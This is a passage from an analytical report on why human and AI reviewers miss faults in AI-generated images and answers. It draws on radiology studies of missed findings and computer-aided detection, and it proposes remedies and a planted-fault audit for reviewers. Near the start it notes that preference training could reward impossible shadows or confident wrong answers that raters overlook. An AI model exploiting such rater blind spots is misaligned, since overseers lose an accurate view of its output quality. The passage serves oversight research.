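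Training on human approval could even make shadows worse. If raters like dramatic lighting and seldom notice inconsistent shadows, the reward model may favour pictures with impossible shadows for the same reason it may favour confident wrong answers.

To test this, researchers could generate pictures from the same prompts before and after preference training, and count faults in bodies, backgrounds and physics separately. They would need something like the geometric test for shadows and a close inspection of every part of the picture, because ordinary annotators would overlook most of the wrong shadows in both sets.

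If hands improved and shadows did not, the raters might not be the reason, because shadows may be harder for a generator to learn from its training pictures. Researchers could separate these explanations by training two copies of the same generator, one on ordinary raters' choices and one on the choices of raters who had checked the background and the shadows. If only the second copy drew better shadows, the cause would be that ordinary raters overlook shadows, rather than that the generator has trouble learning them.

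## Ways to make reviewers check the neglected parts

Researchers have tested remedies for missed faults more thoroughly on radiologists than on reviewers of AI output. They can add an artificial nodule to a scan, or use scans from patients known to have cancer, and count how often radiologists miss the nodule or cancer.

In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT images for lung nodules. The last set included an inserted picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, though an eye tracker showed that more than half of them had looked straight at it. All 25 participants without medical training missed it too. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews this and similar experiments.

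Nobody had asked the radiologists to look for gorillas, so the result is weak evidence of how often they miss cancers. In a later experiment that was closer to real work, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three didn't report the mass and 15 didn't report the lymph nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where nobody would look for a lung nodule. A reviewer checking hands for extra fingers could overlook a slack racket string in the same way.

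Telling reviewers which fault to look for can help a great deal. Hults and colleagues describe a comparison using brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two others, who were told to look for that kind of lesion, found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. The miss rate was 35% without the instruction and 7.5% with it, although different doctors did the readings. All the patients had lesions, so the comparison can't show how many false alarms the instruction would cause.

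A narrow task can also make people miss things outside it. Surgeons and surgical trainees watched a video of an operation with a swab visible near the edge of the picture. Of those who had to count the movements of two instruments, 3 out of 39 noticed the swab, compared with 16 out of 34 who just watched. Instructions to count the fingers on every hand might therefore make reviewers worse at noticing the racket.

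### More than one fault in a picture

A reviewer who finds an extra finger may stop there and never check the racket. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied it with a game called "Ghosts in the Forest", in which people looked for semi-transparent faces hidden in photographs of forests and jungles. Each scene had three versions: one with an obvious face and a faint one, one with only the obvious face, and one with only the faint face. Each participant saw one version of each scene. The faint face was therefore equally hard to see whether or not the obvious one was there.

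Sixty people without medical training found 58% of the faint faces that appeared alone, but only 48% of those that shared a scene with an obvious face. For 18 radiologists, the figures were 69% and 50%. When the untrained participants missed a faint face, they stopped searching after 16.5 seconds on average if it was the only face, and after 12.8 seconds if they had already found the obvious one.

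People who habitually searched longer after finding an obvious face found more of the faint ones (a correlation of 0.54). But they chose how long to search, so carefulness may explain both the longer searches and the extra finds. Searching longer may help less with real medical images. According to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, people who searched for letters on a screen had never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. In one experiment with chest X-rays, however, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed.

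The same review reports that people searching the letters missed fewer second targets when the computer removed the first one as soon as they found it. Talking aloud during the search also reduced misses among radiologists. Checklists apparently did not, but this reading assumes that a "not" is missing from the review's sentence about them. Injecting a dye that makes some areas stand out increased misses, perhaps because it drew attention away from the rest of the image.

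Software for reviewing AI images could cover a fault once the reviewer has marked it, then show the picture again. This would matter most to annotators who have to list every fault, because a reviewer who only accepts or rejects pictures can correctly reject one after finding a single fault, such as an extra finger.

### Computer marks on medical images

Radiologists have long used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas. It is the closest medical equivalent of an AI assistant that points out faults. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) tested it with people who had no medical training and searched mammograms for cancers. A correct mark helped them find the cancer, but they missed many more cancers when the mark was in the wrong place or absent. Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation* describes an earlier experiment by Drew and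 colleagues, in which readers concentrated on the marked areas and spent less time searching elsewhere.

Marks can also affect how people judge what they find. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) reports that people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when the computer had marked somewhere else. This happened in some of the laboratory's experiments but not all.

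Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared three ways of showing the computer's marks. In each condition, students judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The marks were right for 60 of the cancers, in the wrong place for 20 and absent for 20.

| When the marks appeared | Cancers missed |
|---|---|
| With the mammogram (Experiment 1) | 26% |
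| Only if the student asked for them (Experiment 1) | 32% |
| With the mammogram (Experiment 2) | 29% |
| Always, after the student's first answer (Experiment 2) | 21% |

Students who could choose asked for the marks in only 34% of trials. They also raised fewer false alarms than when the marks appeared from the start (17% versus 30%), mainly because they saw fewer wrong marks. Showing the marks after a first answer reduced misses without a clear increase in false alarms. The benefit came mostly from cases with wrong marks. When the marks were correct, students who had already answered missed 11% of the cancers, compared with 6% when the marks appeared from the start. Those students may have trusted their first answer too much.

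The study had no condition without marks, so it can't show whether any of these methods was better than no help. Fewer misses with a similar rate of false alarms should also mean a higher d′, but Kunar found no overall difference in d′ and calls the result puzzling. The students took only about 1.3 seconds for their first answer and half a second for the second, far less time than a radiologist would take.

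Warnings can reduce people's dependence on the software's marks if they are strong enough. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling participants about the software's drawbacks made no difference at first. A stronger warning, with matching instructions, reduced over-reliance, even when cancers were rarer.

### Radiologists with newer AI tools

A good AI tool can improve accuracy even though radiologists look at less of the image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues (2025) tracked where radiologists looked as they read mammograms with and without a tool that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, says it included 12 radiologists and 150 women, 75 of whom had breast cancer.

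HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography* reports that with the tool, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds on the area of the lesion instead of 4.4. Their overall accuracy, the probability that a reader will rate a random woman with cancer as more suspicious than a random woman without it, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The shares of cancers detected and healthy women cleared did not clearly change.

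An average over all the cancers doesn't show what happened to the ones the tool had scored low. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected lesions, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves, deliberately making them wrong a fifth of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the boxes.

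| X-rays | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 with a lesion and a correct box | 70 → 83 | 82 → 99 | 64 → 85 |
| 12 with a lesion and no box | 58 → 67 | 67 → 17 | 42 → 58 |
| 12 without a lesion but with a box | 100 → 92 | 58 → 17 | 100 → 83 |
| 48 without a lesion or a box | 94 → 73 | 65 → 98 | 96 → 88 |

Correct boxes helped everyone. But Radiologist 2, who had five years of experience, seems to have mostly copied the boxes. This radiologist found 8 of the 12 unmarked lesions when working without the boxes and only 2 when working with them. Averages would hide the problem, because Radiologist 2 found about 80% of all lesions either way and was right about more of the healthy patients when using the boxes.

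The other two radiologists found slightly more of the unmarked lesions, though with 12 cases the difference was one or two lesions each. In the cases with correct boxes, the three radiologists as a group spent 4.9 seconds longer on each X-ray and covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs, whereas the radiologists in Gommers's study covered less. So an aid doesn't always narrow the search, and individual readers can react to it in opposite ways. But this was a pilot study, and the readings with boxes always came first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison.

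### Getting reviewers to look

Reducing search errors requires changing what reviewers look at and for how long. For AI images, longer viewing time has the best evidence, because Kamali and colleagues randomly assigned viewing times and found that people recognised more generated images when they had longer to look. Most of the improvement came in the first five seconds, so a company whose reviewers spend a second or two on each picture has the most to gain.

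People remember poorly where they have already looked, but reminding them did not help in one study, *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*. A fixed order of inspection might help more. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026), a guide for radiologists, recommends a structured survey of the whole mammogram before concentrating on the main finding, though the guide did not measure the effect of doing so.

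Software could enforce such a survey by showing reviewers a picture one tile at a time. In the earlier invented example, getting every reviewer to look at the racket raised the share who reported the strings from 18% to 36%. But each tile is also another chance to raise a false alarm. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of sound tiles, they would reject about 17% of sound pictures divided into nine tiles (1 − 0.98⁹). A second person could check any fault reported in a tile. Tiles would also hide faults that are visible only when distant parts of the picture are compared, such as a shadow inconsistent with the others, so reviewers would need to see the whole picture too.

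For text, De Langis and colleagues suggest comprehension questions, which could ask about the end of an answer. The questions would have to cover unpredictable parts of the answer, or raters would learn to read only the last paragraph. A correct reply shows only that the rater read the passage. Raters can accurately repeat a false claim and still believe it, so the question might instead ask them to check one specific claim.

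Varying the order of the material can spread reviewers' attention more evenly. Code reviewers find more bugs in the first file than in the last, so a company could show each reviewer the files in a different order. Two reviewers would then be less likely to neglect the same file, although each would probably miss as many bugs as before.

### Training and explicit tests

Looking at a neglected part doesn't help reviewers who can't tell that something is wrong with it. In Nightingale's first experiment, people missed more than half of the impossible shadows even though the researchers had pointed out the lamppost. Trying harder may not help either. Holmes and colleagues cite an experiment in which neither warnings about the dangers of deepfakes nor cash rewards improved detection, which suggests that people lack the skill rather than the motivation.

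Practice with feedback looks more promising than written tips. Holmes and colleagues' tips changed what people said they checked but not how often they were right. In other studies their paper cites, feedback on each answer helped people detect faked still images, but not higher-quality fakes. Individual lessons with worked examples helped people detect deepfake videos. The half-hour lesson for intelligence analysts clearly made them less suspicious of real photographs, but its effect on generated ones was uncertain.

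Replacing a general impression with a test that has a definite result may be more reliable. To check shadows, for example, a reviewer could draw lines from points on the shadows through the matching points on the objects. If the shadows are consistent, the lines all meet at the light source. Nightingale and colleagues did not teach participants this method in their shadow experiments, so their results don't show how much it would help.

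The difficult step is matching points on an object to points on its shadow. The top corner of a bus stop and the corner of its shadow are easy to pair, but a tree or a person's shoulder has no obvious matching point. Blurred shadows would be harder still. Software could draw the lines once a reviewer had clicked on the pairs, but it would have to allow for small clicking errors, which would otherwise make many correct shadows look impossible.

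Other faults have simpler tests. A reviewer can follow a strap from one end to the other, read a sign aloud letter by letter, or check that every racket string meets the frame. These tests also make the reviewer look at the right place, so they could reduce both search and recognition errors. But they take time, and someone has to know in advance which objects need them.

### Separate scores for accuracy and style

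A rater may notice a false statement and still prefer the answer because it is clearer. Scoring accuracy separately lets the rater record both the error and the preference. In the previous section's example, where 10% of raters noticed the error in a confident answer, the correct answer won 46% of comparisons. If raters judged accuracy separately, and those who missed the error guessed, the correct answer would win 55% of the accuracy comparisons (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5).

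Developers could then decide how much accuracy should count, instead of leaving it to each rater:

total reward = style reward + w × accuracy reward

If 60% of raters prefer the style of the confident answer, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of about 0.41 in style, while the correct answer leads by about 0.20 in accuracy. The correct answer gets the higher total only if w is greater than about 2, so with equal weights the developers would reward the wrong answer.

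Separate scores address decision errors but leave recognition errors mostly unchanged. In Hosking's experiment, annotators marked factual errors separately but still reported far too few, especially in answers that sounded authoritative. The wrong answer would win even the accuracy comparisons if its confident tone led more than 56% of the raters who missed the error to call it more accurate.

Different people could judge accuracy and style, with the fact-checkers seeing a plain version without headings or bold text. A language model could also rewrite both answers in the same tone, although it might change a claim or remove an error. Testing this would require answers with known errors, some in their original style and some rewritten in a neutral one.

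### AI assistants for reviewers

An assistant could draw boxes around possible faults in a generated picture, as medical software does on an X-ray. But it may miss the same faults as the people who labelled its training data. The software of Burgess and colleagues, for example, zooms in only on people, faces and hands. If reviewers relied on it as heavily as Radiologist 2 relied on the boxes, they would catch more errors in hands but miss more in objects such as rackets.

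Suppose a reviewer working alone would catch 70% of faulty hands and 40% of faulty objects, while an assistant marks 90% of the hands but only 10% of the objects. A reviewer who just copied the assistant's marks would catch more faulty hands but fewer faulty objects. If most of the faults were in hands, the overall detection rate would rise, and the company might never notice the drop for objects.

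Kunar's results suggest that reviewers should make their own marks before seeing the assistant's. The assistant could also mark only objects, lettering and shadows, which people tend to neglect. Reviewers would still have to judge each mark. If the assistant were often wrong, they would learn either to reject sound pictures or to ignore its marks.

Other assistants gather evidence instead of pointing out faults. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that did this for an agent's log, but it barely improved people's judgements, and they became more confident in the wrong results they accepted. An assistant for fact-checking could show the relevant passage beside each claim, so raters wouldn't have to open the cited page. But if it chose a misleading passage, a rater might check it carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. It would be safer to label such material as evidence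 to check and to leave out green check marks, which look like verdicts.

### What AI reviewers miss

AI models can also review output by themselves. They don't get tired, and they can read the last line of an answer as easily as the first. But they may also miss errors, and not necessarily the same ones people miss.

The models were also less consistent than their single-try scores suggest. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average score fell to 86%. So on roughly one question in ten, a model could be right once and wrong the next time. A company could run an AI reviewer several times on slightly different crops of a picture and send the picture to a person if the verdicts differ. This would not catch faults that the model misses every time.

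Using several models may help less than it seems. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had language models grade answers to questions that were mostly about Korean culture. Combining the verdicts of several large models improved accuracy only slightly and was less accurate than using GPT-4o alone. The researchers suggest that the models were too similar to correct one another. The judges also failed to penalise false statements that people had inserted into answers. The models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how many such errors current models would miss, but similar models may still share gaps.

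A person and a model are more likely to miss different things. Suppose a person catches 40% of faulty objects and a model catches 50%. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 70% (1 − 0.6 × 0.5). If the model catches everything the person does, the total stays at 50%. False alarms also add up. If each wrongly flags 10% of pictures without faults and their mistakes are unrelated, together they wrongly flag 19%. Before relying on such a team, a company would need to know what each member tends to miss.

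### An audit with planted faults

A company can measure which parts its reviewers neglect by planting faults in known places. One design starts with 100 real photographs that each show a face, a hand, an object and some background. Editors make four faulty versions of each photograph, with a single fault in the face, the hand, the object or the background. They also put a version without a fault through the same editing software, so that reviewers can't identify the faulty versions by traces of editing. This design resembles that of Hollingworth and colleagues, and it avoids the problem with New's photographs, which showed people and objects in different scenes.

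The four faults should be about the same size and equally easy to recognise. The company can check how recognisable they are by showing enlarged crops to other people and keeping only the faults that nearly all of them notice. Matching the faults makes it easier to tell whether reviewers neglect a place or find its faults harder to recognise. The results won't show how many bad pictures get through in practice, because natural faults differ in size and difficulty.

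Each of five reviewers then sees every photograph once, with 20 in each version. The company mixes in 700 other sound photographs, so each reviewer judges 800 pictures, 10% of them faulty. Reviewers mark everything that looks wrong and then decide whether to reject the picture. Marking a planted fault but accepting the picture counts as a decision error.

At the end, the company points to each fault the reviewer did not mark and asks whether anything is wrong there. The counts below are invented. Each row covers 100 planted faults, and the last column shows how often reviewers marked the same place in the 100 fault-free versions.

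| Location | Marked in normal review | Recognised only when pointed out | Still missed | False marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 82 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Hand | 76 | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Object | 48 | 30 | 22 | 4 |
| Background | 30 | 28 | 42 | 3 |

Reviewers found 34 more faults in faces than in objects. The margin of error from chance alone is about 12 either way, and the full margin is somewhat larger because only five people made all the judgements. Reviewers also marked faultless faces three times as often as faultless objects, so part of the difference arises because they were readier to object to faces. The d′ values are 2.1 for faces, 2.0 for hands, 1.7 for objects and 1.4 for the background, so the difference is much smaller than in the raw counts.

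The middle columns help in choosing a remedy. When reviewers were shown where to look, they reported 30 of the 52 object faults they had missed, so guided inspection could raise the detection rate for objects from 48% to 78% at most. They reported only 28 of the 70 missed background faults, and most of the rest would call for training or explicit tests. Some reviewers will say yes to anything they are asked about, so the company should also point to places without faults. If reviewers called 10% of those places faulty, only about 28 of the 30 object faults and 23 of the 28 background faults would be real recognitions. Pointing also gives reviewers a second look, so they may have already looked at some of these faults, but too hurriedly to recognize them.

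To test a remedy, the company can randomly assign it to half of a larger group of reviewers and compare hits and false marks in each location between the two halves. More hits on objects would mean little if false marks on objects rose just as fast, or if reviewers began to miss faults in faces.

The share of faulty pictures also matters, because people miss more of what they rarely see. In an experiment that Kunar describes, people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the trials, 16% of those that appeared in a tenth and 30% of those that appeared in a hundredth. If only 1% of reviewers' usual pictures have faults, an audit with 10% faulty pictures would make them look better than they are. At 1%, the same 80 planted faults would require 8,000 pictures per reviewer, which the company could spread over several weeks of ordinary work without announcing the days. Researchers similarly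 added a mammogram with a known cancer to a clinic's normal workload, and trained readers missed it 30% of the time.
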